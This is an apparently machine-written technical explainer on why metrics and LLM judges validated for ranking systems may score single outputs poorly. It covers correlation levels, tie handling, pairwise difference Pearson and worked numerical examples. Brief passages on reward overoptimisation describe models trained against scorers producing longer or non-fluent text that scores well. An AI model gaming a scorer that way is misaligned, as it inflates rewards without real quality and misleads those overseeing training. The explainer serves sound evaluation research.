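# Using Metrics and Judges Validated for Ranking Systems to Score Individual Outputs

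## One score, two uses: ranking systems and scoring single outputs

In automatic evaluation, a program instead of a person grades the text or code that a language model produces. Machine translation researchers adopted it early because developers changed their systems daily and a human evaluation took weeks or months. The grading program is called a scorer, and the model or pipeline whose outputs it grades is called a system. The input is the document, source sentence or programming task that an output responds to.

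Developers originally used scorers to compare systems. They would run two translation engines on a few hundred sentences, average each engine's scores and keep the engine with the higher average. They now also use these scores to judge single outputs, such as when choosing which of eight answers to show a user or which attempts to reward when training a model. A scorer can rank systems almost perfectly and still be unreliable at identifying the better of two answers to the same question.

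### Kinds of scorer

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed measuring a machine translation by its overlap with human translations of the same sentence. The metric counts how many of the output's words, and sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in a human reference. A word earns credit only as often as it occurs in a reference, so "the" repeated seven times scores two out of seven against "The cat is on the mat". A brevity penalty lowers the score of outputs that are too short. ROUGE, from 2004, applies the same idea to summaries by counting the words and word sequences that a summary shares with one written by a person. Both metrics give a low score to a good paraphrase that uses different words.

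COMET, a neural metric for translation, replaces the counting with a trained model. To build it, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) further trained a pretrained multilingual language model on human judgements of single translations. COMET takes the source sentence, the translation and a human reference, and outputs a quality score.

A scorer can check code by running it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test calls the program on a known input and checks the result. For a function that should add one to every number in a list, a test might supply 1, 2, 3 and check that the function returns 2, 3, 4. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem.

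An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes judges that compare two answers and either name the better one or declare a tie, and judges that give a single answer a mark, with or without a reference solution. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

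### Reward models, and two literatures on one task

Like COMET, a reward model takes an input and an output and returns a score. It comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each and shifts towards outputs that score well. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces the history. In the 2010s, researchers used overlap metrics as the training score for translation and summarisation, and some of the resulting models wrote non-fluent text that scored well. Meanwhile, researchers in game playing and robotics were training models on human feedback, and by 2020 others had applied that method to summarisation, using a dedicated reward model in place of the human. Metrics still tend to be specialised, while one reward model may have to grade everything from poems to refusals.

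Gehrmann complains that metric builders and reward-model builders seldom read each other's work. From 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of the citations in each field's papers were to the other field, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other reward-model work. The count is rough because it relies on keywords in titles and abstracts.

Two small experiments go with it. The first used the hard part of a translation benchmark for reward models. CometKiwi, a 2022 relative of COMET with 550 million parameters, picked the translation that humans had rated higher in 86% of English-to-Chinese cases, against 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese into English it did much worse than GPT-4o, at 59% against 77%. The second experiment tested judgments of whether a summary is attributable to its source article. A metric fine-tuned for that task correlated at 0.59 with human verdicts, while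 the best of six LLM judges reached 0.50. The metric had the advantage of training on the same kind of data, and neither result establishes that metrics are better in general. But the paper introducing the translation benchmark had called for "more sophisticated mechanisms" without trying a translation metric, so its field does seem to have missed relevant work in a neighbouring one.

### How a scorer earns trust

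Researchers usually validate a scorer by collecting human ratings of some outputs and computing how closely the scores correlate with them. What the correlation shows depends on which scores and ratings they compare. Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on five "systems": three commercial translation engines and two human translators. BLEU's score for each system correlated at 0.99 with the average ratings of native English speakers and at 0.96 with those of bilingual judges. Both correlations measure system-level agreement, and each is computed from five points.

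Metrics were often first validated only at the level of whole systems. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a survey of metrics, lists only system-level evidence for the first validations of BLEU, ROUGE and AlpacaEval LC, a GPT-4-based leaderboard score that corrects for answer length. The first validations of other metrics, such as BERTScore, also included evidence about single segments of text.

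Developers usually test reward models in a way that is closer to scoring single outputs: they check whether the model prefers the same response in a pair as a person did. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), though, most of these benchmarks cover isolated aspects of performance that may have little to do with how the model performs in use. Gehrmann adds that they reward picking the best response and ignore calibration, which is whether the size of a score is meaningful.

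### What each use compares

A leaderboard compares systems by the difference between their average scores, so the scorer can be wrong about many single outputs as long as its mistakes do not favour one system. As *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes, most translation metrics score each segment first and then aggregate the scores. Every output therefore has its own score, which is easy to use for other purposes whether or not anyone has checked it.

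Best-of-n selection uses scores on single outputs to choose among n candidates generated for the same input, keeping the one with the highest score. Only the order of those candidates matters, especially which one ranks first. A judge can therefore overrate every answer to an easy question by the same amount without doing harm, but it does a lot of harm if it cannot tell the candidates apart. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives the example of four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and has an expected quality of about 0.74.

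Choosing the best of several outputs can bring large gains if the scorer can tell good outputs from bad ones. A version of Codex, the code model that Chen and colleagues built, solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when unit tests were used to pick the winner and 44.5% when the pick was based on the model's average confidence in each token. The same tests were used for picking and grading, so a wrong program that passed them would have counted as a success. Selection also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges for research agents, accuracy fell when the judge had to find one verified run among four to seven faulty ones instead of comparing it with a single alternative. Some of that fall is expected, because having more options lowers the chance of guessing correctly.

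When a team filters training data by keeping every example above a cut-off, it applies the same cut-off to outputs from different inputs. A score of 7 therefore has to mean the same quality on a hard question as on an easy one. The most harmful errors are false passes, so the team needs to know the false-pass rate, which is the share of bad outputs that score above the cut-off. If the team instead keeps the best and worst of several answers to each prompt to make preference pairs for training, it is again comparing candidates for one input.

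In reinforcement learning, the scorer grades the outputs of the model being trained, called the policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small models this way on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted share of criteria met became the reward. Their training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question (here eight) and uses each answer's reward relative to the rest of the group. If all eight get the same reward, the group provides no learning signal. Like best-of-n selection, training therefore depends on differences between answers to the same input, but the size of those differences matters as well as the order. Training also repeats the comparison thousands of times, and the policy keeps changing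 in response.

### The inference in question

If a scorer's averages rank systems in the same order as people do, it doesn't follow that the scorer can correctly rank the candidates for one input. Nor does it follow that the scorer can tell whether a given output is good enough. Papineni and colleagues drew neither conclusion. They wrote that BLEU needs to match human judgement only when averaged over a test corpus, a principle they summed up as "quantity leads to quality", and that its scores for individual sentences will often differ from human judgement.

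Conversely, a judge that scores single responses well may not rank systems well. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) observe in *JuStRank* that people choose LLM judges by their accuracy on single responses and then use them to rank systems. They used 48 judge configurations, including reward models, to score the responses of 63 systems to 500 instructions, and compared the resulting rankings with a human ranking. The judges that did better on single responses did not always rank systems better. A ranking depends on how a judge's errors are distributed across systems, which a count of errors on single responses doesn't show.

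### Random error, systematic error and error under optimisation

Random error doesn't consistently favour any system, so averaging removes it. For example, BLEU penalises the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" if all the references happen to read "economy of East Asia". Papineni and colleagues could accept this because such accidents affect all systems alike and cancel out over a whole test set and several translators' styles. Choosing between two translations of one sentence involves no averaging, so such an accident may determine which one scores higher.

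Systematic error pushes scores in one direction, and more data does not reduce it. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded them with rephrased copies of the same items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 judged the padded version better in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. This bias can leave a ranking intact if every system pads equally, but a system that is wordier than the rest will rise. The judges also tended to favour whichever answer came first. Putting the answers in random order turns this systematic error into random error, which cancels out over many comparisons but still affects each one in full.

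The remaining type of error appears only when outputs are optimised against the scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, which works on ordinary answers. Optimising against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better. A validation set of ordinary answers may not reveal the error, since it may contain few long, uninformative ones.

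This is a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The expected damage depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy. If ξ follows a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of G, very large discrepancies are more common than very large values of G. M and G then become negatively correlated among the top values of M, so higher scores in that range tend to go with worse outputs.

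A scorer can fail on single outputs well before people or training algorithms start to optimize for its scores, which is when Goodhart's law applies. When Rei and colleagues tested COMET on pairs of English-to-German translations of the same sentence, their best version agreed with the human ordering in about 71% of pairs, and BLEU agreed in about 62%. The test set excluded pairs whose human ratings were within 25 points of each other, so the remaining pairs were easier to order.

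Landesberg also tested an LLM judge whose scores no model had been trained against. GPT-5 scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many teams would accept. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. Much of the 0.47 correlation reflected differences between prompts that had drawn good answers from all the candidates and prompts that had drawn bad ones, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt.

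## How to read a published validation: the level at which agreement was measured

Landesberg's two correlations for GPT-5, 0.47 and 0.27, come from the same scores and the same reference labels. They differ only in which answers the calculation compares with each other. A published validation often gives only one correlation, and its label may not show how it was calculated. In translation research, for example, "segment-level correlation" can refer to any of three calculations. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, complain that some papers don't clearly describe how they grouped the scores. On a standard set of human-rated summaries, every change in the correlation method altered the ranking of the metrics somewhat, and changing the grouping altered it most.

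### Four correlations from one table

Suppose N systems each produce an output for the same M inputs. Write xᵢⱼ for the scorer's score of system i's output on input j, and zᵢⱼ for the human rating of that output. The scores and the ratings each form a table with one row per system and one column per input. The formulas below follow *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) and *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), with corr standing for whichever correlation coefficient a paper uses. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the scores and ratings follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's depend only on their order.

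| Agreement | Formula | Relevant use |
|---|---|---|
| System-level | corr over i of ( (1/M) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ , (1/M) Σⱼ zᵢⱼ ) | Choosing between systems |
| Within-input | (1/M) Σⱼ [ corr over i of ( xᵢⱼ , zᵢⱼ ) ] | Choosing among candidates for one input |
| Pooled | corr over all i and j of ( xᵢⱼ , zᵢⱼ ) | Applying one cut-off to outputs for many inputs |
| Per-system | (1/N) Σᵢ [ corr over j of ( xᵢⱼ , zᵢⱼ ) ] | Finding the weak outputs of one system |

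System-level agreement averages each row first, so it uses only N points, often a dozen or so. Within-input agreement measures how well the scorer orders the outputs in each column, then averages over the columns. Pooled agreement ignores rows and columns and treats the table as N × M separate points, which comes closest to what filtering with a single cut-off requires. Per-system agreement is measured within one row at a time, which suits a company that runs a single translation engine and wants to know which sentences to send to a human translator.

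The names vary from paper to paper. Within-input agreement is "summary-level" in the 2021 summarisation paper, "group-by-item" in *Ties Matter* and "input level" in Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues also use "item level", which is easy to confuse with "group-by-item" but refers to per-system agreement, where the same table is grouped by system instead of by input.

### A worked example

Three systems, A, B and C, each answer three inputs. Each cell gives the human score first and the metric's score second.

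| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 / 9 | 6 / 4 | 6 / 4 | 7.00 / 5.67 |
| B | 6 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 5.33 / 5.00 |
| C | 3 / 1 | 4 / 6 | 4 / 6 | 3.67 / 4.33 |

The metric's averages rank the systems A, B, C, the same order as the human averages. Both sets of averages are evenly spaced, so the system-level Pearson correlation is exactly 1.0. Pooling all nine outputs gives a correlation of 0.68, which looks respectable. Within inputs, the correlation is 1.0 for input 1, where the metric orders the outputs correctly, and −1.0 for inputs 2 and 3, where it reverses them. The average of these three correlations is −0.33.

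A team that used this metric for best-of-n selection would pick A's output on input 1 and C's output, the worst of the set, on the other two. Its picks would average a human score of 5.67, compared with 5.33 for random choice and 7 for perfect choice. The team would do better to use the metric once to identify A as the best system and then take A's output every time, which in this example also averages 7.

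Per-system agreement also looks excellent, at 1.0 for both A and C. It is undefined for B, because the metric gives B a 5 every time and a correlation needs some variation. The bad picks are visible only in the within-input figure. The pooled figure is high because the outputs for input 1 are far apart on both scales, and those gaps outweigh the two reversed orderings, which involve outputs only a point or two apart.

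Real metrics show the same kind of gap. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, notes that BLEU's correlation with human ratings for translation into English was above 0.9 for systems and below 0.5 for single segments. Wei still thought the system-level figure was the relevant one in practice because researchers used BLEU to compare systems.

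### Agreement about which inputs are hard

The example leaves out agreement about which prompts had higher-scoring answers on average, which raised GPT-5's pooled correlation. Landesberg found that differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference labels. Given those shares, if GPT-5 had ordered the answers to each prompt no better than chance, the pooled correlation would have dropped only from 0.47 to about 0.41.

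In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) tested the problem with a language model trained on human ratings to predict a translation's quality from the source sentence alone. They call such deliberately handicapped scorers sentinels. They ranked it alongside the metrics submitted in 2023 to WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, for its yearly metrics contest. On Chinese-to-English data, the sentinel ranked fourth by pooled correlation, ahead of COMET, and third by per-system correlation. When they grouped the translations by input, the sentinel came last because it gives every translation of a sentence the same score, while GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to mark translation errors, rose from seventh to joint first.

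The four metrics that beat the sentinel in the pooled ranking correlated more strongly with the sentinel's scores than with the human ratings. For XCOMET-Ensemble, the correlation was 0.75 with the sentinel and 0.65 with the human ratings. Perrella and colleagues suspect that these metrics have learned the same shortcuts as the sentinel, though they grant that similar architecture and training data explain part of the resemblance.

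Pooling is still the only one of the three groupings that tests whether a scorer can tell good outputs from bad ones in absolute terms, as Perrella and colleagues concede. Gao and colleagues compared 12 correlation measures using 32 metrics and six datasets. Pooled Pearson correlation performed best, separating pairs of metrics most clearly and giving the most stable rankings when they split the data in half. But these are tests of reliability. A correlation measure that gives metrics credit for recognizing hard inputs will do so in both halves of a dataset, so its ranking of metrics may be stable but still wrong for someone choosing among candidate outputs.

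### Ties

Any measure based on order needs a rule for ties, and ties are now common. In WMT's 2022 English-to-German data, expert raters gave the same score to both translations in 53% of pairs translating the same sentence, mostly because neither translation had any errors. Scorers vary widely in how often they give ties. According to *Ties Matter*, COMET-22 gave equal scores to 1.3% of those pairs, while GPT-4, when prompted for a score, did so for about 70%.

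Kendall's tau, for years the usual statistic at WMT, works by counting pairs of outputs. Let C be the number of pairs that the scorer and the humans order the same way, and D the number they order in opposite ways. Let Th be the pairs tied only in the human ratings, Tm the pairs tied only in the scorer's, and Thm the pairs tied in both. The version that WMT used in 2021 and 2022 is

tau-b = (C − D) / √( (C + D + Th)(C + D + Tm) )

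The tau-b formula leaves out pairs that are tied in both the human scores and the scorer's output, so a scorer gets no credit for recognising that two translations are equally good. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations that humans scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One scorer outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another outputs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and gets six pairs wrong because it ranks the four equal translations. Their tau-b values are almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.77. Under three variants that WMT used in other years, the second scorer gets a perfect 1.0.

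Ties can also remove inputs from the calculation. If a scorer gives every output for an input the same score, tau is undefined, and researchers drop that input from the average. Deutsch and colleagues raised the tau-b of Metric-X, a trained metric, by a large margin just by sorting its scores into a few buckets, because the difficult inputs then dropped out. Dropped inputs also affected the real contest, where MaTESe, a metric that produces many ties, beat Metric-X by 0.281 to 0.270, but its average covered 773 inputs and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 inputs, Metric-X scored 0.296.

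Their replacement is pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that the scorer either orders correctly or correctly treats as tied:

accuracy = (C + Thm) / (C + D + Th + Tm + Thm)

On its own, this would unfairly penalize metrics like COMET, which almost never give two translations exactly the same score and so would miss nearly every human tie. Tie calibration corrects for this by trying different thresholds, treating two outputs as tied when their scores differ by less than the threshold, and keeping the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the test data.

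The resulting accuracies need to be read with care because their baseline varies between datasets. A scorer that declares every pair a tie is right exactly as often as the humans tie. On the 2022 English-to-German data, such a scorer got 0.534 and the best metric only 0.605. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 0.193 for a source-only sentinel in 2025, when human ties were rarer. An accuracy of 0.55 was therefore poor on the 2022 data but close to the best on the 2025 data.

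Perrella and colleagues also object that calibrating on the test data favours scorers with finely graded scores, because a threshold can adjust their number of ties much more precisely. They added random noise to GEMBA-MQM's scores, too little to reverse the order of any two different scores. In a version of the test with no human ties, the noisy copy ranked second and the original second to last. Calibrating on separate data doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking then depends on whether the two datasets have similar shares of ties.

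When a scorer is used to select outputs, its ties matter mainly when humans rate the candidates differently, because the choice is then left to chance. If humans rate two candidates equally, it makes no difference which one the scorer picks, so credit for spotting that tie is worth little. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and tied on 66.5% of pairs, while the reference labels tied on 16.1%. Where neither tied, GPT-5 agreed with the labels 67.6% of the time. Counting GPT-5's ties as half right lowers that to 55.2%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A paper that reported only the 67.6% would be accurate but would mislead a team that wanted to pick answers.

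### Counting how large the differences are

Pairwise accuracy treats all mistakes alike. Reversing two nearly equal translations costs as much as preferring a disastrous one to a perfect one. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, propose Pairwise Difference Pearson, or PDP, to fix this. For each input, they take the difference in score between every two outputs, in both directions, and do the same with the human ratings. They then put the differences from all inputs together and compute one Pearson correlation:

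PDP = Pearson over all inputs j and all pairs of systems i, k of ( xᵢⱼ − xₖⱼ , zᵢⱼ − zₖⱼ )

No difference crosses from one input to another, so knowing which inputs are hard earns nothing, and a source-only sentinel gets zero.

Dilanni and Deutsch also object to averaging a separate Pearson correlation for each input. Each correlation uses fewer than 30 outputs and rescales their scores to the range within that group. If every translation of a sentence is perfect except for one with a trivial error, that error becomes an extreme outlier and has as much influence as a serious error in a translation of another sentence.

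Two results support PDP. On English-to-German data from 2024, a sentinel metric given only the translation, which can therefore assess fluency but not accuracy, ranked sixth of 26 by pairwise accuracy and 16th by PDP. On 2023 data, Dilanni and Deutsch entered two further rounds of human ratings as if they were metrics. These ranked first and second by PDP, but fifth and eighth by pairwise accuracy. This is good evidence if a second human rater should beat every metric, which seems reasonable but is not guaranteed. PDP's main weakness is that a single extreme score can change it a lot.

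PDP and the average of per-input correlations can differ widely. In the three-by-three example, PDP is 0.71 and the average is −0.33, because the differences on input 1 are several times as large as the others and largely determine PDP. Landesberg's within-prompt correlation also gives more weight to prompts with larger differences. It subtracts each prompt's average from the scores and the labels and correlates what remains, which is mathematically the same as PDP when every prompt has equally many answers. Two papers could therefore both report "within-input" agreement for the same scores and give these two different values.

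Both figures are valid, but neither directly measures how good the picks are. PDP gives more weight to inputs where the outputs are far apart, which is sensible if a team mainly fears large errors, while an average of correlations counts every input equally. In the example, the metric's picks achieve a fifth of the possible gain over random choice, which is hard to guess from either number. *Beyond Correlation*, by Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, argues more broadly that correlation gives little idea of how a metric will perform at newer jobs such as filtering data and re-ranking translations.

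### A wide range of quality makes any scorer look good

Correlation depends on how much the systems differ in quality as well as on the scorer's accuracy. Suppose a scorer's average for a system equals the system's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the systems' true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation is about 10 / √(10² + 5²) = 0.89. If the systems' true quality has a standard deviation of only 2 points, the expected correlation is about 2 / √(2² + 5²) = 0.37, even though the scorer is just as accurate.

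One or two outlier systems can inflate a metric's correlation with human ratings. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-analysed the 2019 WMT results for English to German, where two of the 22 systems had human scores far below the rest. With all 22 included, the correlation with human ratings was 0.97 for BLEU and 0.92 for YiSi-2, which compares the meaning of a translation with that of its source. Without the two outliers, BLEU fell to 0.81 and YiSi-2 to −0.01, so YiSi-2's high correlation had depended on those two systems.

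Outliers can also lower a scorer's correlation with human scores. YiSi-2 overrated one bad English-to-Russian system, and its correlation was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 without it. Removing outliers is therefore informative but isn't a neutral correction, and Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the trimmed figure. Correlations over very few systems are also unreliable. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 over the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 over those ranked first to fourth.

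LLM judges also find it easier to rank systems that differ widely. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) point out in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* that validations of judges for search results often use dozens of such systems, while practitioners more often compare a few strong systems or small variations of one. In their experiments, the judges had limited ability to detect small but statistically significant differences.

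Wei advises people who run validations to include both baselines and state-of-the-art systems, built in a variety of ways, so that the conclusions apply more widely. This is sound advice, but including such a mix also tends to raise the correlation. It would help readers if validations reported the correlation for the closest systems as well as for the whole field.

The range of quality among single outputs matters in the same way. Deutsch and colleagues (2021) compared two sets of human ratings of news summaries. Metrics generally correlated better with the ratings in the set whose creators had deliberately sampled summaries with high and low metric scores than in the set sampled at random. Deutsch and colleagues think this mixture made the first set easier to score. Best-of-n candidates are usually harder to score because they all come from one model.

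### How firm the number is

Even a correlation measured at the right level may be very imprecise. Deutsch and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling both the systems and the inputs. On the randomly sampled summaries, from 16 systems and 100 articles, the 95% interval for ROUGE-2's system-level tau ran from −0.09 to 0.84. By their estimate, ROUGE-2 therefore orders between 9% and 54% of system pairs wrongly.

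The reliability of a confidence interval also depends on what researchers resample. When Deutsch and colleagues resampled only the inputs, their nominal 95% intervals for system-level correlation contained the correlation measured on new systems and inputs just 58% to 70% of the time. Resampling both systems and inputs raised that to between 82% and 98%. Testing on more inputs therefore can't make up for having few systems.

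The human ratings also contain noise. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that this noise prevents even an ideal metric from agreeing perfectly with the ratings, and that the maximum possible agreement isn't known exactly. A high correlation may also be due to chance and not appear again in a second round of ratings.

Longer outputs can raise agreement by averaging out some noise. In *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level*, Deutsch, Juraska and colleagues (2023) joined up to ten consecutive sentences into paragraphs and scored those. Segment-level accuracy rose for every metric, including those trained only on single sentences, except one that produced many ties. They suspect that errors in the human and metric scores partly cancel within a paragraph. A segment-level figure for paragraphs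 is therefore partly an average, and someone choosing between single sentences should expect lower agreement.

### Questions to put to a validation table

The 2025 WMT results are good practice, because GPT-4.1 ranked first for systems and 18th for single segments.

- **What level does the figure describe?** The WMT table reports two. GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 for systems and 0.489 for segments, while YiSi-1, an older metric based on similarity to a human reference, scored 0.791 and 0.558.
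- **How did the authors group the outputs?** Lavie and colleagues grouped segments by input, so the segment column is relevant to choosing among translations of one sentence.
- **What did they do about ties?** They used tie calibration. Humans tied on about 19% of pairs, so random ordering without ties would score about 0.40. Claude 4 scored 0.352, and the likeliest explanation is that it gave many translations equal scores. Part of GPT-4.1's low rank may have the same cause.
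- **How far apart were the systems?** The organisers chose around 20 per language pair to cover a wide range of quality. They also had humans rate only the half of the inputs on which the translations differed most. Both choices probably made agreement easier.
- **How uncertain is the figure?** The ranks group metrics that a significance test could not separate, but they don't show how much each score would change with other systems or raters.
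- **Who produced the outputs?** Each candidate came from a different system, and some of those systems had optimised for metrics. Without them, COMET's system-level score rose from 0.709 to 0.770. A team sampling eight translations from its own model would need to test the scorer on samples from that model.

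## Why errors that cancel in an average decide single choices

A scorer can rank systems well but single outputs badly, as GPT-4.1 did at WMT, because averaging removes only some parts of a score. Writing the score as a sum shows which parts averaging removes.

### The parts of a score

Treat the human rating zᵢⱼ as the true quality of system i's output on input j. Split it, and the score xᵢⱼ, like this:

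zᵢⱼ = sᵢ + dⱼ + mᵢⱼ

xᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ

- sᵢ is the general quality of system i.
- dⱼ is the effect of the input's difficulty, which raises or lowers every system's output alike.
- mᵢⱼ is the candidate's own merit, meaning how much better or worse this output is than that system usually manages on an input of that difficulty.
- bᵢ is bias, an error that the scorer repeats across system i's outputs.
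- eᵢⱼ is noise, an error that varies from output to output and averages zero.

To rank systems A and B, a developer averages each system's scores over M inputs and subtracts:

x̄_A − x̄_B = (s_A − s_B) + (b_A − b_B) + (m̄_A − m̄_B) + (ē_A − ē_B)

Difficulty cancels because both systems answered the same inputs. If the noise is independent across inputs and has variance σₑ², the average noise over M inputs has variance σₑ²/M. The average merit shrinks in the same way. The bias doesn't shrink, so with enough inputs the comparison converges to the true difference in quality plus the difference in bias.

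Now suppose a team samples two candidates, 1 and 2, from a single model for the same input. System quality, difficulty and bias are the same for both, so they cancel:

x₁ − x₂ = (m₁ − m₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

A choice between individual outputs depends entirely on their merit and on noise in the scores. Averaging removes both from a ranking of systems, so evidence that a metric or judge ranks systems well doesn't show that it can choose well between individual outputs.

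Some invented numbers show how much more reliable a metric can be for ranking systems than for scoring single outputs. The systems' quality has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the candidates' merit has one of 10. Each system answers 400 inputs, so noise of 20 points on a single output shrinks to 20/√400 = 1 point in a system's average.

| Scorer | System-level correlation | Correlation among one model's candidates |
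|---|---|---|
| Noise of 20 points, no bias | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Noise of 40 points, no bias | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Noise of 20 points, bias varying by 5 points across systems | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Doubling the noise hardly affects the ranking but nearly halves the correlation that matters for selection. Adding bias makes the ranking less accurate but doesn't affect selection. With more inputs, the first two system-level figures would approach 1, but the third could never rise above about 0.71.

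Real biases usually depend on some feature of the text rather than on which system wrote it. If a scorer overrates length, a system's average length contributes to bᵢ, while differences in length among its answers contribute to eᵢⱼ. Within one input, that second part looks like noise, but running the scorer again doesn't remove it, because repetition removes only errors that change between runs. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a test of 21 LLM judges, found two judges in commercial use that had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but severe position bias.

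### A judge that is right 60% of the time

The same thing happens with verdicts instead of scores. Suppose system A gives a better output than system B on 60% of inputs. A judge compares the two outputs each time and is right 60% of the time, whichever output is better. It prefers A either correctly, when A is better, or mistakenly, when B is better:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

If A is better on a share a of inputs and the judge is right with probability q, the judge prefers A with probability ½ + ½(2a − 1)(2q − 1). When a and q are both 0.6, for example, the judge's errors shrink A's lead from 20 points to 4. They can't reverse the lead as long as q is above one half.

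Over 500 inputs, A receives an average of 260 of the judge's votes, with a standard deviation of about 11, so the judge ranks the better system first about 81% of the time. Over 5,000 inputs, it does so about 99.8% of the time. A perfect judge would need only about 20 inputs, rather than 500, to reach 81%.

On any single pair, however, the judge is still wrong 40% of the time, and judging more pairs doesn't change that. A team that let this judge choose between A's and B's output on every input would get the better one 60% of the time, the same as if it always used A.

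Now give the judge a slight preference for B, so that it is right on 57% of the inputs where A is better and on 63% of those where B is better. Its preference for A drops by three points:

0.6 × 0.57 + 0.4 × 0.37 = 0.49

With more data, this judge becomes more likely to wrongly name B: it does so about 67% of the time over 500 inputs, 92% over 5,000, and almost 100% over 50,000. Its accuracy on single pairs has only dropped from 60% to 59.4%, so a check of single verdicts would probably miss the change.

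On test sets of the usual size, most of the error left after averaging is bias. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* separated bias from the rest of metrics' error by repeatedly resampling the outputs and ratings of 261 translation systems. BLEU disagreed with the human ordering on 14.1% of system pairs, and it would still order 12.7% wrongly with unlimited test sentences and noise-free human labels. On 17 summarisation systems, ROUGE-4 had an error of 29.6%, of which 29.4 points were bias. Human raters, whom the paper assumes to be unbiased, had an error of 6.5% on translation, all of it due to the limited number of ratings. A metric with little bias can therefore rank systems more accurately than a small human evaluation.

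### Pooled correlation as a sum of two parts

Pooled correlation involves no averaging over a system's outputs, but part of it is credit for recognising hard inputs. An output's score can differ from the overall average because the average for its input is high or low, and because the output is above or below that input's average. The same is true of its rating. The covariance of scores and ratings is exactly the sum of a part from differences between inputs and a part from differences among outputs for the same input. The first part measures the credit for recognising hard inputs.

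Let Bₓ be the share of the variance in the scores that lies between inputs, and B_z the same share for the ratings. Then

r_pooled = r_between √(BₓB_z) + r_within √((1 − Bₓ)(1 − B_z))

where r_between is the correlation between the inputs' average scores and average ratings, and r_within is the correlation between what remains after subtracting those averages.

Suppose 80% of the variance lies between inputs on both sides, which is close to what Landesberg measured for GPT-5. The formula becomes r_pooled = 0.8 r_between + 0.2 r_within. A judge with r_between = 0.6 and r_within = 0 has a pooled correlation of 0.48, and so does a judge with r_between = 0.5 and r_within = 0.4. Only the second is useful for picking answers. Landesberg states the general result that two datasets can share any pooled correlation between 0 and 1 and still have any two levels of recovery.

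The equation is much older than language models. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gave a rearranged version of it for people living in regions. Sociologists of the time often lacked data on individuals, so they drew conclusions about people from correlations between regional percentages. Robinson called these ecological correlations and used the 1930 US census to show how misleading they could be. The percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate correlated at 0.946 across the nine census divisions, but being Black and being illiterate correlated at 0.203 across individuals.

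The correlation could also change sign. Immigrants were somewhat more likely than other residents to be illiterate, with a correlation of 0.118 across individuals. But divisions with more immigrants had lower illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.619 across divisions. That can happen if immigrants settle mainly in places where the rest of the population is more literate.

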